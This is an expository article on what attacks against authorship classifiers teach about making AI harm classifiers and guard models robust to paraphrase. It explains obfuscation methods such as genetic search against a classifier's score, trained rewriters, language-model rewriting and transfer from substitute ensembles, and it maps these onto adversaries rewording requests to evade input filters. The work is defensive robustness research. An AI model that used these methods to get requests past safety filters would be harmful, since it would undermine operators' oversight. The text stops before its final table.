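# What attacks on authorship classifiers teach about making harm classifiers robust to rewriting

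## Authorship classifiers, harm classifiers and what rewriting changes

Stylometry is the measurement of writing style. Its best-known use is authorship attribution, deciding which of several candidates wrote a text. A stylometric classifier is a program that does this from measurable habits, such as how often a writer uses common words. Scholars have applied such programs to anonymous essays and disputed plays, and courts in Britain and the United States have admitted stylometric evidence. An employer could use the same methods to identify a whistleblower, so for about twenty years researchers have also studied obfuscation, which means rewriting a text to hide who wrote it without changing its meaning.

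A harm classifier labels a text harmful or harmless under a policy. Companies that run AI systems use these classifiers to screen users' requests and the systems' answers. Rewriting is a problem here too, because users can reword a request that would fail the check. How much the builder of a harm classifier can learn from attacks on authorship classifiers depends on how the two kinds of label differ.

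### How a stylometric classifier works

The standard example is the *Federalist Papers*, essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published anonymously in 1787 and 1788 to persuade New York to ratify the United States Constitution. Lists attributed to Hamilton and to Madison disagree about who wrote 12 of the essays. Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, tried to identify who wrote each of the 12 by counting words.

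Sentence length could not distinguish Hamilton from Madison, since their sentences average 34.55 and 34.59 words. Topic words were worse, because they could mislead: the rate of "war" goes up in any essay about the armed forces, whoever wrote it. Mosteller and Wallace called such words "contextual" and regarded them as dangerous. They wanted words that a writer uses at a steady rate on any subject, and they found them mainly among the function words (articles, prepositions and conjunctions), which carry little meaning of their own. The best was "upon", which Hamilton used about three times per thousand words and Madison about once in six thousand.

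The simpler of their two methods already has the parts of a modern classifier. From 117 candidate words they picked 20, using 23 papers by Hamilton and 25 by Madison. Each word received a weight: the difference between the two men's typical rates, divided by a measure of how widely those rates varied from paper to paper. A paper's score is the weighted sum

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀

where each x is the rate of one word in the paper and each w is that word's weight. High scores point to Hamilton. Mosteller and Wallace then scored 48 other papers of known authorship, which had played no part in choosing the words. Hamilton's averaged 0.92 and Madison's −0.38, and a cut at the midpoint, 0.27, sorted all 48 correctly. Eleven of the disputed papers fell well below the cut, on Madison's side. No. 55 came out slightly above it.

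Their main method used Bayes' theorem, which multiplies the initial odds by a likelihood ratio to give the final odds. In their example, a 2,000-word paper contains "also" four times. If Hamilton typically used the word 0.25 times per thousand words and Madison 0.5 times, the probability of that count would be 0.00158 for Hamilton and 0.0153 for Madison. This one word would therefore shift the odds about tenfold towards Madison. If the words are treated as independent, their ratios can be multiplied together. Using this method, they attributed all 12 papers to Madison, and most later studies agree.

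Mosteller and Wallace had grouped their words beforehand by how strongly they suspected that topic influenced their use. On the papers used to select the words, the two most suspect groups separated the authors by 2.7 and 1.3 standard deviations. On fresh papers, the separation fell to 0.9 and 0.3, while that for "upon" rose from 3.3 to 3.8. A feature can perform very well in training because it happens to track something other than the label.

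Later classifiers also count character n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive characters. *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) gives the example of "The quick brown fox", whose three-character runs begin "the", "he " and "e q". Because the runs cross word boundaries, far more of them are common than words are, and they have proved more reliable than frequent words when the texts differ in genre or topic. *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (2019), however, reports a comparison in which single words did best, followed by runs of two and then three characters. Software can also tag each word as a noun, verb and so on, and count the tags.

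In *Adversarial Stylometry*, Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt (2012) combined all of these in Writeprints-Static, a set of 557 features that they adapted from a much larger one.

| What the program measures | Features |
|---|---|
| Function words | 403 |
| Common two-character runs | 39 |
| Single letters | 26 |
| Part-of-speech tags | 22 |
| Special characters | 21 |
| Common three-character runs | 20 |
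| Digits | 10 |
| Punctuation | 8 |
| Word count, average word length, number of short words | 3 |
| Character count, share of digits, share of capitals | 3 |
| Vocabulary richness (words that occur only once or twice) | 2 |

A text thus becomes a vector of 557 numbers, few of which depend on what the text is about. Brennan and colleagues took about 6,500 words from each author, cut them into passages of roughly 500 words, and trained a support vector machine on the vectors. This standard algorithm looks for the boundary that leaves the widest margin between classes. Anyone repeating the experiment can use *writeprints-static*, an open-source package that reproduces the feature list as closely as the published description allows.

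*Defending against Authorship Identification Attacks*, a survey by Wang (2023), reports that a classifier with several hundred features of this kind can identify the right author more than 90 percent of the time among 50 candidates, and more than 20 percent of the time among 100,000. This requires several thousand words of known writing from each candidate, usually several hundred words of the questioned text, and a rough match in genre and register. Accuracy falls when the match is poor. *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023) cites work on blogs, tweets and Reddit comments in which function words ranked among the best features but were still "far from sufficient" for attribution from one medium to another.

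Authorship attribution assumes that the true author is on the list of candidates. Authorship verification drops that assumption and decides only whether the same person wrote two texts. Both have the same form of training problem, which Wang describes as finding the parameters that minimize the total error between predicted and true labels, given examples x with labels y. The label is a name in attribution but yes or no in verification, which makes verification more similar to harm classification. An obfuscator, a program that automates obfuscation, succeeds against an attribution classifier if the classifier outputs any wrong name, but against a verifier it has to produce one particular answer.

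### How a harm classifier works

A harm classifier also learns from labeled examples, but its labels come from a policy. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) states its policy as a "constitution" of harmful and harmless categories and generates training texts from both. Adding the harmless texts improved robustness by over 40 percent, which the paper attributes to a better-defined boundary between harmful and harmless content.

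An input filter is a harm classifier that an operator applies to a user's request before the AI system answers it. A guard model is a harm classifier built from a language model. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an openly released guard model, is designed as an input filter. The operator can use its verdict to allow, block, log, reroute or escalate a request.

Instead of being given a list of 557 features to count, a guard model takes in the words in order, and training determines which of their properties affect the result. This gives it a chance of representing what a request means, which a table of function words could never do. But it also leaves the builder with no list to inspect, whereas Mosteller and Wallace could remove "war" from theirs.

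A harm classifier outputs a score, which a threshold turns into a label. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) describes a guard model as a function that maps a text to the probability that it is safe, with a threshold at 0.5. Other classifiers output the probability of harm instead. The threshold can be adjusted, but moving it to catch more harmful texts also raises the false positive rate, the share of harmless texts that the classifier flags. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the smaller version of HaloGuard 1.0 flagged 4.3 percent of harmless prompts and missed 9.5 percent of harmful ones.

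The midpoint of 0.27 served the same purpose for the *Federalist*. Mosteller and Wallace saw that No. 55 lay near the midpoint and called it hard to judge. An automatic filter with a single threshold can't mark a text as hard to judge, because it gives every text over the threshold the same label, no matter how far over it is.

A threshold that works for one body of text can also fail badly on another. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) examines detectors that use a language model's internal activations. With thresholds set on other data, the main detectors blocked most of the harmless requests that the researchers had matched to harmful ones. Some additional classifiers blocked fewer of these harmless requests but missed many harmful ones.

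### Meaning, style and the two labels

Suppose that a text consists of a meaning and a style. Wang gives six sentences with almost the same meaning, among them "We could not find the right care-giver for her" and "Finding her a satisfactory attendant had us in a predicament". A writer habitually prefers some kinds of sentence over others, and the author label depends on those habits. Rewriting keeps the meaning and replaces the style. If the new style has no connection with the writer, no stylometric classifier could do better than chance on style alone.

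In practice obfuscation is usually less thorough than that. Wang staged a small case with 17 candidate authors and one withheld sample in the role of an anonymous post. A support vector machine using function-word frequencies ranked the true author first, with a probability of about 0.18 against 0.06 for a random guess. Wang then put the sample through round-trip translation, into German and back into English, and the true author dropped to third. Third of 17 is a failure for the classifier, though hardly a sign that every trace has vanished. (People with no training in stylometry have done better by hand, in an experiment by Brennan and colleagues that Wang, Juola and Riddell later repeated.)

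The harm label is supposed to depend on the other component. What makes a request harmful is what it asks for, and a faithful rewrite by definition asks for the same thing. The evidence is therefore still in the text. Pinneri and Louizos state the requirement formally: for an original text a₀ and every paraphrase aᵢ that preserves its meaning,

label(G(aᵢ)) = label(G(a₀)).

It is reasonable to expect a harm classifier to give the same verdict when a request is reworded without changing its meaning. If it blocks one wording and passes another, it must be giving weight to surface features, because the meaning is the same in both. The same expectation would make no sense for an authorship classifier facing perfect obfuscation, because the rewritten text no longer contains the evidence needed to identify the author.

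Surface cues can make a classifier flag harmless text as well as miss harmful text. One guard model that Pinneri and Louizos tested gave the harmless refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98. It gave another harmless refusal, "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations", a score of 0.41, which is on the unsafe side of the threshold. The word "unsafe" may well have lowered the second score, though a single pair cannot establish that. More generally, HaloGuard 1.0's developers say that a guard model that relies on keywords catches many unsafe prompts but also turns away people who use the same words for legitimate reasons, such as journalists, teachers and security staff.

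The builder of a harm classifier has to keep style from affecting a judgment about meaning. This is the reverse of the contextual-word problem that Mosteller and Wallace faced, where they had to keep topic from affecting a judgment about style.

There is some evidence that a program can represent a text's meaning without representing much of its style. In *From Small to Large Language Models*, Jeong and Rockova (2025) tested embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent a text, on the *Federalist Papers*. They trained classifiers on embeddings from six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3. The squared-error loss on papers of known authorship was between 0.12 and 0.18. Giving every paper the same score would produce a loss of about 0.17, so several of the embeddings were of almost no help. A much smaller statistical model, built on counts of the words Mosteller and Wallace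 had chosen, reduced the loss to 0.002. Jeong and Rockova explain that embeddings mostly capture meaning and place stylistic alternatives close together. In one older model, "while" and "whilst" are nearly as similar as "king" and "queen".

That blurring makes attribution fail, but it is desirable in a harm classifier. The result is only an encouraging sign, because the experiment covered 65 papers by two men. The guard models that Pinneri and Louizos tested are also built from language models, and all of them changed some labels under paraphrase.

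A miss on a rewritten text also does not necessarily mean that the classifier learned surface cues. A trivial edit can change the label of a text that scored 0.51, which shows little more than that the case was close. Pinneri and Louizos therefore count label changes separately for texts that the model had scored with confidence, and treat those as the more serious failures. If the rewrite changed the text's meaning, the new label may be correct.

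### Where the comparison strains

Style and meaning are harder to separate than the argument requires. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025), researchers trained language models on altered versions of eight authors' works. One version kept only the content words, another kept only the function words, and a third replaced every word with its part of speech. Content words and function words both carried an author's signature, but parts of speech alone did so reliably for only three of the eight. A program thus recognizes authors partly by what they write about and the nouns they use for it. A rewriter who preserves the meaning preserves some of that evidence, so perfect obfuscation is an idealization.

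For harm classifiers, a change of style can change what is being requested. A question placed inside a piece of fiction may still be a request for the same usable information, with a character's name attached, or it may now be a request only for a scene in which somebody has that information. A sensible policy may label the two differently. HaloGuard 1.0's training data depend on this distinction. For every harmful subcategory, its developers generated harmless counterparts that keep the topic and the risky vocabulary and change only the intent or the framing. Because framing is sometimes part of what a text means, a test that always treats it as style will count some correct labels as errors.

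The comparison is also weaker because the readers differ. An obfuscated letter has to make sense to people, who tolerate a good deal of awkward prose. A rewritten harmful request has to get past the filter and still make sense to the AI system behind it, which rules out changes that garble the request. The evidence of harm is therefore still in the text, but it may take a reader as capable as the system to recognize it. Filters are often much smaller than the systems they protect, since an operator has to run them on every request. The smaller HaloGuard model has only 0.8 billion parameters. Some misses may therefore occur because the filter could not understand the rewritten text at all. Better training data would not necessarily fix this, and attribution offers little guidance because its classifiers never need to understand the letter.

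Research on authorship classifiers and research on harm classifiers differ in whom they treat as the adversary. Brennan and colleagues illustrate obfuscation with Alice, who publishes an anonymous letter about harassment and unpaid overtime at her company, and Bob, the manager who wants to find her. Bob has about 100 employees and can collect 6,500 words by each of them from reports and emails. The classifier is a threat to Alice, and rewriting protects her. Wang accordingly calls the person running the classifier the adversary and the rewriting a defense, while writers on harm filters call the person rewriting the adversary and the classifier a defense.

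A writer trying to hide their identity usually does not know which authorship classifier will be used on their text, and may get only one attempt. A person rewording requests to a public AI system can often tell from the reply whether an attempt failed, and can try again. Results on hiding authorship that were obtained without feedback from the classifier may therefore understate what a harm filter has to withstand.

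None of this removes the basic asymmetry, but it does mean that anyone applying the failures of authorship classifiers to harm classifiers should sort them first. Failures in which a rewrite erased the evidence of authorship don't carry over, because the evidence of harm survives rewriting. Other failures happened while plenty of evidence remained, because the classifier relied on a few features that were easy to change. Brennan and colleagues cite a 2006 study of the *Federalist Papers* by Gary Kacmarcik and Michael Gamon, who found that 14 changes per thousand words were enough to switch a paper's attribution from Madison to Hamilton. Kacmarcik and Gamon altered the word counts and not the essays themselves, so their figure shows how fragile the classifier was but not how hard the rewriting would be. A harm classifier could be fragile in the same way, and a remedy that worked for stylometry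 might then work for it too.

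## Specifying the rewriting a classifier must withstand

A claim that a harm classifier withstands rewriting is incomplete unless the classifier's builder specifies who does the rewriting and what resources they have. A classifier might stop a weak adversary, who rewords a text once, but be useless against a strong one, such as a program that tries thousands of versions and keeps the one the classifier scores lowest.

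### What to write down

Wang describes obfuscation with a short formula. A text x has the true label y, and the rewriter adds a change δ that makes the classifier f give some other label:

x′ = x + δ, with f(x′) ≠ y

Scrambling the text with random words might satisfy this, as Wang points out, but the message would be lost. The formula also leaves open how the rewriter found δ. So the builder has to settle some further questions. What may the rewriter change: single words, sentences, anything at all? What has to stay the same, and how will anyone check? What does the rewriter know about the classifier, and how many texts can they run through it? With the answers filled in, the rewriter's task is to find an x′ among the permitted rewritings of x such that

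f(x′) ≠ y and s(x, x′) ≥ m, using at most q queries to f.

Here s measures how similar two texts are in meaning, and m is the lowest similarity at which they still count as the same text. The classifier's robustness against this adversary is the share of texts for which the adversary fails.

Rewriters differ in how much they know about the classifier. A rewriter with white-box access has the program itself and can calculate how a small change in the input affects the score. A rewriter with black-box access can submit texts and see the output, which may be a score or only a label. A rewriter with neither can still build or borrow a substitute classifier, tune the text to evade it, and rely on the text also evading the original classifier, which is called transfer.

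When the builder is unsure what to specify, *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* offers a rule from computer security, which is to set a low bar for the attacker's success and a high bar for the defender's. The survey applies this rule to writers who fear identification, and concludes that a 20 percent chance of being picked out of 100,000 bloggers is a real threat. For a harm filter, the attacker is the rewriter, so the builder should resolve every doubt in the rewriter's favor.

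Authorship obfuscators are useful here because researchers have built them at almost every level of access and published how well they work.

### Rewriting without the classifier

The weakest of these adversaries produced no text. Kacmarcik and Gamon (2006), in *Obfuscating Document Stylometry to Preserve Author Anonymity*, imagined that Madison wanted to hide his authorship of the 12 disputed *Federalist* papers and worked out which word counts he would have to change. They built a decision tree, which classifies by a series of threshold tests, starting with the word that best separates the authors. They recorded that word and its threshold, deleted the word from the data, built a new tree, and repeated this until the trees did no better than always answering "Hamilton".

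Their first attempt, which adjusted the top-ranked words, left half of the papers attributed to Madison. They then kept only the 35 words that make up at least 0.1 percent of one author's text, and adjusted the first 14. No. 49 required six more uses of "upon", nine fewer of "on", seven more of "to" and 20 smaller adjustments, for a total of 42 changes in 3,849 words. The average over the 12 papers was 14.2 changes per 1,000 words. After these changes, five classifiers built on word lists from earlier studies assigned every paper to Hamilton. Confidence in Madison fell by 75 percent in the classifier that used 70 words, and by 99 percent in one that used only three.

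Editing the sentences themselves would also have changed the counts of other words, an effect the experiment left out. Even with the edited counts, a technique called unmasking still linked the papers to Madison. Unmasking repeatedly removes a classifier's strongest features and measures how fast its accuracy falls, since two texts by the same author become hard to tell apart once their superficial differences are gone. Adjusting all 35 words, at 25 changes per 1,000, weakened the link further. Kacmarcik and Gamon concluded that a classifier with the minimum number of features is brittle.

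They also suggested that a program could guide a writer through the changes, and in 2012 other researchers released one, Anonymouth. According to Wang, its users had trouble following advice based on a large feature set, so the developers cut it down to nine measures of complexity, such as sentence length. With ten candidate authors, the edited texts lowered a classifier's accuracy by 70 percent. But that classifier used the same nine measures, and no one had tested the texts against a richer set of features.

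DS-PAN simplifies a document by fixed rules, without a human writer or any access to the classifier. Castro-Castro and colleagues wrote it in 2017 for PAN, a series of text forensics competitions. It expands contractions or introduces them, whichever goes against the author's habit. It also replaces words with synonyms from a thesaurus and deletes discourse markers, many parentheses, and the explanatory phrases that follow a name.

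Wang reports a 12.8 percent drop in accuracy across 44 authorship verifiers from earlier PAN competitions, and drops of between 3.8 and 11 percent for six other entries. These modest drops deserve some weight because verification is closer to harm classification than attribution is. Results against attribution classifiers vary widely. In *A Girl Has No Name* (2019), Mahmood, Ahmad and colleagues reimplemented DS-PAN and ran it on groups of five and ten authors, taken from the essays that Brennan and colleagues had collected and from a corpus of blogs. Accuracy fell by 7 to 35 percentage points for a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) trained on the Writeprints-Static features, and by 0 to 13.5 points for a neural network trained on word embeddings. On the same five essayists, the same rewriting lowered the random forest's accuracy by 30 points and left the neural network's unchanged.

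### Searching with the classifier's score

Mahmood and colleagues' own program, Mutant-X, uses the classifier as a guide. It is a genetic algorithm, a search that makes random variations on a solution, keeps the best and varies those again. It starts from the original document and works in rounds:

1. It makes five mutants of each document in the current population. A mutant differs from its parent in 5 percent of its words, chosen at random, each replaced by a word of similar meaning.
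2. It crosses some of the mutants, joining the first half of one to the second half of another.
3. It scores every document on two counts: how confident the classifier is in the true author, and how close the text remains to the original.
4. It keeps the five best for the next round.

The search stops when the classifier attributes the text to someone else, or after 25 rounds. It takes replacement words from word embeddings, which place words that occur in similar contexts close together. Because this also puts "good" near "bad", the researchers adjusted the embeddings to move words of opposite sentiment apart.

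The score, or fitness, of a version x of the original A is

F(x, A) = 1 / [αC(x) + (1 − α)(1 − M(x, A))]

where C is the classifier's confidence in the true author and M is METEOR, a measure of overlap in wording from 0 to 1 that gives credit for synonyms. Mahmood and colleagues set α to 0.75, so hiding the author counts three times as much as staying close to the original. Suppose one mutant has a confidence of 0.6 and a METEOR score of 0.8. Its fitness is 1/(0.45 + 0.05) = 2. Another has lost much more of the wording, with a METEOR score of 0.5, but has brought the confidence down to 0.4. Its fitness is 1/(0.30 + 0.125), or about 2.35, and it wins. Nothing in the formula sets a floor under M, so Mutant-X has no equivalent of the m in the specification above. It only prefers, among the versions that succeed, the one with the highest METEOR score.

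The search can use about 60,000 queries on a single essay. One run can score 5 mutants in the first round and 25 in each of the other 24, for a total of 605, and the researchers allowed 100 runs per document. This count excludes the crossed versions, and a run that succeeds early uses fewer queries.

Mutant-X cut the random forest's accuracy on five essayists from 87 percent to 23, close to the 20 percent expected from random guessing. With ten essayists, accuracy fell by 59 points. On blogs, where the classifier had far more training text per author, it fell by 24 points with five authors and 39.5 with ten. The neural network's accuracy fell by between 12 and 44.5 points. Mutant-X beat DS-PAN in all eight comparisons and kept more of the original wording, with METEOR scores around 0.5. However, the essay tests were small, and one of the five authors contributed only one test document.

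### Training a rewriter against a classifier

Mutant-X runs a new search for each document. *A4NT* (Shetty, Schiele and Fritz, 2017) moves that computation into training. It uses a neural network of the kind then used for machine translation to rewrite one class of writer's English in the style of another. No corpus exists in which, say, teenagers and adults have written the same sentences, so the network learned from a classifier instead of from paired examples. The network rewrites a sentence, and the classifier predicts whether the result belongs to the target class. The two train in alternation, the classifier to detect rewritten sentences and the network to get them accepted.

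Training minimizes a weighted sum of three penalties. For an original sentence x, a rewritten one x′ and a target class t, they are

- style: −log p(t | x′), which is small when the classifier assigns x′ to the target class;
- meaning: −log P(x | x′), which is small when a second network, translating in the opposite direction, could recover the original;
- fluency: −log M(x′), which is small when a language model trained on the target class finds the sentence probable.

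The style penalty requires white-box access to a classifier, because training backpropagates through it to find changes that would lower the penalty. This classifier can differ from the one eventually applied to the text, and the researchers tested on separately trained classifiers.

In the headline result, a network trained to fool the classifier rewrote speeches by Barack Obama and Donald Trump, and the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and reaches 1 for a perfect classifier, fell from 1.00 to 0.00. Most of that drop did not depend on training against the classifier. When a plain network trained only to reproduce one man's sentences rewrote the other man's speeches, the F1 score was 0.12. Both networks badly distorted the speeches, with scores near 0.3 on METEOR, a measure of similarity to the original text.

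The blog data are better evidence of what the classifier's guidance adds. The corpus had 19,320 bloggers, labeled by age group (teenager or adult). The plain network lowered the F1 score only from 0.88 to 0.85. Three versions of A4NT lowered it to 0.32, 0.20 and 0.08, while guessing would score 0.54. The versions that lowered the score more also kept less of the original wording. Later networks have been tested with more candidate authors. Wang lists one from 2022 that compresses a text into a vector, adds noise and writes a new text from the result. It lowered accuracy from 90 to 14 percent with 62 candidates.

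### Language-model obfuscators

A general language model can rewrite any text on request without being trained against a classifier or querying it. *JAMDEC* (2024) shows that even a small, old model can do this. The program extracts keywords from the original, uses GPT-2 XL to generate many passages that must contain them, and filters out all but the best.

Fisher, Hallinan and colleagues (2024) took a more deliberate approach in *StyleRemix*, defining seven dimensions of style, including sentence length, formality, sarcasm and the use of function words. They had GPT-4 Turbo rewrite texts in 16 directions along these dimensions, then used the rewrites to train 16 adapters, small add-on modules that each steer a language model with 8 billion parameters in one direction. To disguise an author, StyleRemix measures which of the author's habits differ most from a group's average and applies the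 adapters that move the text towards that average, giving more weight to those for habits further from it. Merging four adapters into the model takes less than five seconds.

Fisher and colleagues tested it on 14 authors in four groups, with three authors each for the speeches and the novels. Their classifiers were fine-tuned language models that averaged 94 percent accuracy on the original texts. The table gives the percentage of that accuracy that each method removed, so its figures are not directly comparable with those for Mutant-X, which are in percentage points.

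| Method | Speeches | Novels | Scholarly essays | Blogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleRemix (merged adapters) | 41.2 | 28.6 | 9.2 | 41.0 |
| JAMDEC | 29.2 | 24.9 | 6.1 | 56.4 |
| Trained paraphraser | 24.1 | 10.8 | 0.8 | 22.2 |
| Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, told to rewrite | 16.8 | 11.3 | 2.5 | 18.9 |
| Fixed stylometric rules | 15.1 | 13.5 | 4.6 | 12.1 |

JAMDEC's high figure for blogs came with a greater loss of content, since its rewrites there scored 45 out of 100 for content similarity, against 74 for StyleRemix. The Llama 3 row should worry a tester most, because telling a large model to rewrite is the obvious way to generate test cases, yet it worked hardly better than fixed rules and no better overall than using the 8-billion-parameter version of the same model. StyleRemix did more with the smaller model because it had information about which writing habits to change. If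 harm classifiers behave similarly, generic rewrites are an easy test for a filter to pass.

No attack worked well on the scholarly essays. Even the best variant of StyleRemix left the classifier with almost nine-tenths of its accuracy.

The newest programs combine such parts. *Occluded Oculus* (2026) chains translations through several languages, paraphrases line by line, and has a locally run model with 9 billion parameters rewrite the text repeatedly, each time under a new persona. *I Am No One* (2026) uses style-aware paraphrasing, and *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026) uses synthetic text. Papers disagree about how much prompting alone can achieve. *Occluded Oculus* quotes a recent conclusion that imitation by language models "erodes the assumption" of a stable authorial fingerprint, whereas *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting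 does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) reports the finding stated in its title. These conclusions may be compatible, because impersonation requires matching one particular style, and a text that fails to match it could still be unrecognizable as its real author's work.

### Transfer to an unseen classifier

Mutant-X's figures apply to a rewriter that can query the classifier it is trying to evade. Mahmood and colleagues also tested the essays that had evaded their random forest on other classifiers, and there the rewriting barely reduced accuracy. A support vector machine using the same features was 90 percent accurate both before and after the rewriting. The neural network improved slightly, from 73 percent to 77. The accuracy of a vote among six classifiers fell from 93 percent to 90.

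Text rewritten to fool one classifier may not fool another. One reason is that the search for a rewrite stops as soon as it fools its own classifier, which leaves the text barely past that classifier's decision boundary. Another is that classifiers trained for the same task can depend on quite different evidence. *Avengers Ensemble! Improving Transferability of Authorship Obfuscation* (Haroon, Zaffar and colleagues, 2021) lists the five most important features for each of two classifiers trained on the same essays, a random forest and a support vector machine. The support vector machine's were the words "by", "and", "was", "in" and "that". The random forest's included "is", "had", the letter "a" and the digit 1. The lists do not overlap, so a rewriter who tunes a text to one classifier may never change the features the other depends on.

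Haroon and colleagues replaced the classifier inside Mutant-X with an ensemble of ten support vector machines, which decided by majority vote. Each used 30 features drawn at random from the full set. They also let the search run for its full number of rounds instead of stopping at the first success. For groups of five authors, they ran eleven classifiers on the rewritten essays, some with different software and features, and counted how many essays each misclassified. The third column below averages the eight classifiers that had no counterpart inside any version of the obfuscator.

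| Classifier inside Mutant-X | Essays misattributed by the same kind of classifier | By eight other classifiers | By all eleven | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 93.7% | 12.3% | 18.3% | 0.40 |
| Random forest | 28.2% | 19.4% | 21.7% | 0.42 |
| Ensemble of ten | 71.9% | 33.3% | 38.0% | 0.36 |

Just 28.2 percent of the rewritings still worked against the random forest, even though the obfuscator and the opponent used the same algorithm and features. The only difference was that the researchers had retrained the opponent with different random choices. The support vector machine's figure was high, at 93.7 percent, because the opponent was the identical program.

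Beating ten classifiers at once carries over better to an unseen classifier because it requires larger changes to the text. A classifier divides the space of possible texts into regions, one per author, and obfuscation moves a text across a boundary. Any single classifier's boundary has quirks, places where a few word changes are enough to cross, and a search that receives feedback from that classifier alone will find them. Classifiers with different features have different quirks, so exploiting a quirk in one of the ten won't change the majority vote, and the search has to move the text further and in more respects at once. Haroon and colleagues describe the ensemble's boundary as roughly the average of its members' boundaries. An unseen classifier's boundary probably lies near that average, so a text that has crossed the ensemble's boundary by a good margin has a fair chance of having crossed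 the unseen one too. The larger changes also explain the lower METEOR score.

The percentages somewhat overstate the damage because they include any essays that a classifier would have misattributed even before rewriting. Some of the classifiers were probably weak to begin with. In Mahmood and colleagues' tests on five essayists, a neural network with a similar set of simple features was right only 60 percent of the time on untouched texts. This affects the absolute numbers more than the comparison between the rows.

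Haroon and colleagues built 40 ensembles whose members disagreed to varying degrees. Unexpectedly, the more the members disagreed, the worse the rewritings transferred, probably because these ensembles give low-confidence scores, which are a poor guide for the search. The researchers think this result may be specific to Mutant-X.

A4NT seems to contradict this, because it trained against a single classifier and still transferred well to others. On the age task, ten classifiers not used in its training averaged an F1 score of 0.85 on the original blogs and between 0.19 and 0.53 on the rewritten ones. But all ten were neural networks for the same task, much like the classifier A4NT trained against, and Haroon and colleagues cite earlier work in which transfer depended strongly on how similar the two models were. The version of A4NT that kept the most of the original wording also transferred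 least.

This matters for harm filters because many guard models descend from the same few families of language models, so a rewriting tuned against one of them might transfer more like A4NT's than like Mutant-X's. If so, keeping a filter secret would protect it less than the failures of Mutant-X suggest, and testing it with rewritings tuned against a single substitute would underestimate the risk.

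### The adversaries a public filter faces

The table sets the authorship adversaries side by side. Its third column counts only queries to the classifier that the text will finally meet.

| Adversary | Knowledge of the classifier | Queries to it | Effort | Constraint on the rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing word counts (Kacmarcik and Gamon) | None, but needs texts by the candidate authors | None | About 14 changes per 1,000 words, by hand | None, since no text exists |
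| Fixed rules (DS-PAN) | None | None | One pass of a program | Only what the rules allow |
| Language model (JAMDEC, StyleRemix) | None | None | Seconds to minutes per text, after any training | Keywords kept, or a model trained to rewrite faithfully |
| Search on a substitute (Mutant-X with an ensemble) | None, but needs similar training data | None | Ten classifiers to train, then a long search per text | METEOR as part of the score |
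| Search on the target (Mutant-X) | Its score for any text | Up to about 60,000 per text | A long search per text | METEOR as part of the score |
| Trained rewriter (A4NT) | Internals of the target or of a similar classifier | None once trained | Training a network for each pair of styles | Penalties for lost meaning and fluency |

An input filter on a public AI system certainly faces the attacks in the rows for fixed rules and language models, because they require no access to the filter and anyone can run the programs. Its designers should also expect the attacks in the substitute row, now that developers release guard models openly. The first row has no direct counterpart, because a guard model has no short list of counts for an attacker to adjust.

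How well an attacker can search by querying the target classifier depends on the feedback and the number of attempts. A user normally learns only whether a request went through, which guides a search much less well than a score that reveals every small improvement. The operator also controls the number of attempts. At 1,000 requests a day, one account would need two months to make the 60,000 queries that Mutant-X may use on one essay, although several accounts could share the work and a better search might need far fewer queries. The operator therefore partly chooses the q in the specification, and any claim of robustness should state its value, which is 1 for a filter tested with one rewriting per request.

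The last row depends on what the developer has published. An operator who deploys an openly released model unchanged, such as HaloGuard 1.0, has to assume that the adversary has an exact copy and can query it without limit or detection.

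## Testing with a control group

A classifier may do worse on rewritten texts partly because they differ from the old ones in subject, length or genre. The best-known experiment on disguised writing could not separate these effects from the effect of rewriting. A replication 14 years later could, because it had a control group, and a tester can use much the same design on a harm classifier.

### The 2012 experiment

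Brennan and colleagues recruited writers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They received 100 submissions and kept the 45 that followed the instructions. Each writer supplied at least 6,500 words of earlier formal writing, such as school essays and work reports, and wrote two new pieces of about 500 words. For the first, the writer described their neighborhood, as if for a college application, while trying to hide their style without any advice on how to do so. For the second, the writer read 2,500 words of Cormac McCarthy's novel *The Road*, then narrated their own day in the third person in imitation of McCarthy. The imitation always came second because the researchers feared that anyone who had just imitated McCarthy would do it again when asked to hide their style. The task took about an hour.

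Brennan and colleagues then used three classifiers to identify the writers. The first was the support vector machine with the 557 Writeprints-Static features, and the second was a neural network that used nine simple measures, such as average sentence length. The third compared vocabulary, giving more weight to a shared word if it had many synonyms, since the writer had passed over more alternatives. For each number of candidates from 5 to 40, they drew 1,000 random groups of writers and averaged the results.

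The baseline was tenfold cross-validation on the earlier writing, which divides the texts into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine. The support vector machine got about 82 percent right with 40 candidates. The neural network's accuracy ranged from 63 percent for the smallest groups to 25 percent for the largest.

The neural network and the synonym method did no better than chance on the obfuscated essays, and the support vector machine did only somewhat better. Accuracy on the imitations was near or below chance. When the researchers added McCarthy's prose to the training texts, the classifiers attributed up to 67 percent of the imitations to McCarthy, although the support vector machine did so about half as often as the others. None of the participants was a professional writer or knew stylometry. Many said afterwards that they had hidden their style by "dumbing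 down" their writing, and the essays do have shorter sentences and simpler words.

Round-trip translation looked much weaker. Brennan and colleagues tested it on passages by 12 writers from an earlier collection, using the statistical translation software of the time. With Google's service, the accuracy of a support vector machine based on the nine simple measures fell from 65 percent to 46 percent after translation through Japanese and to 50 percent after translation through German. The synonym method's accuracy hardly changed, going from 84.5 percent to 84.8 percent with Japanese and 80.5 percent with German. They concluded that translation did not protect a writer well enough to be useful.

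### The control group

Wang, Juola and Riddell (2026), in *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment*, first reran the analysis on the original essays and found the same steep drops. They then repeated the experiment with new writers they had recruited on the same website in 2019.

In the original study, every obfuscated essay was about a neighborhood and every imitation was about a day, so the method of disguise and the writing task changed together. In the replication, everyone described a neighborhood and wrote only one essay. The researchers randomly assigned writers to obfuscate their style, to imitate McCarthy, or, as a control, to write with no instruction about style. For the translation test, they ran the control group's essays through Google Translate, which by then used neural networks.

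The table gives the accuracy of the support vector machine with the Writeprints-Static features. Each group of writers supplied its own candidates, and there were too few imitators for a test with 20 candidates.

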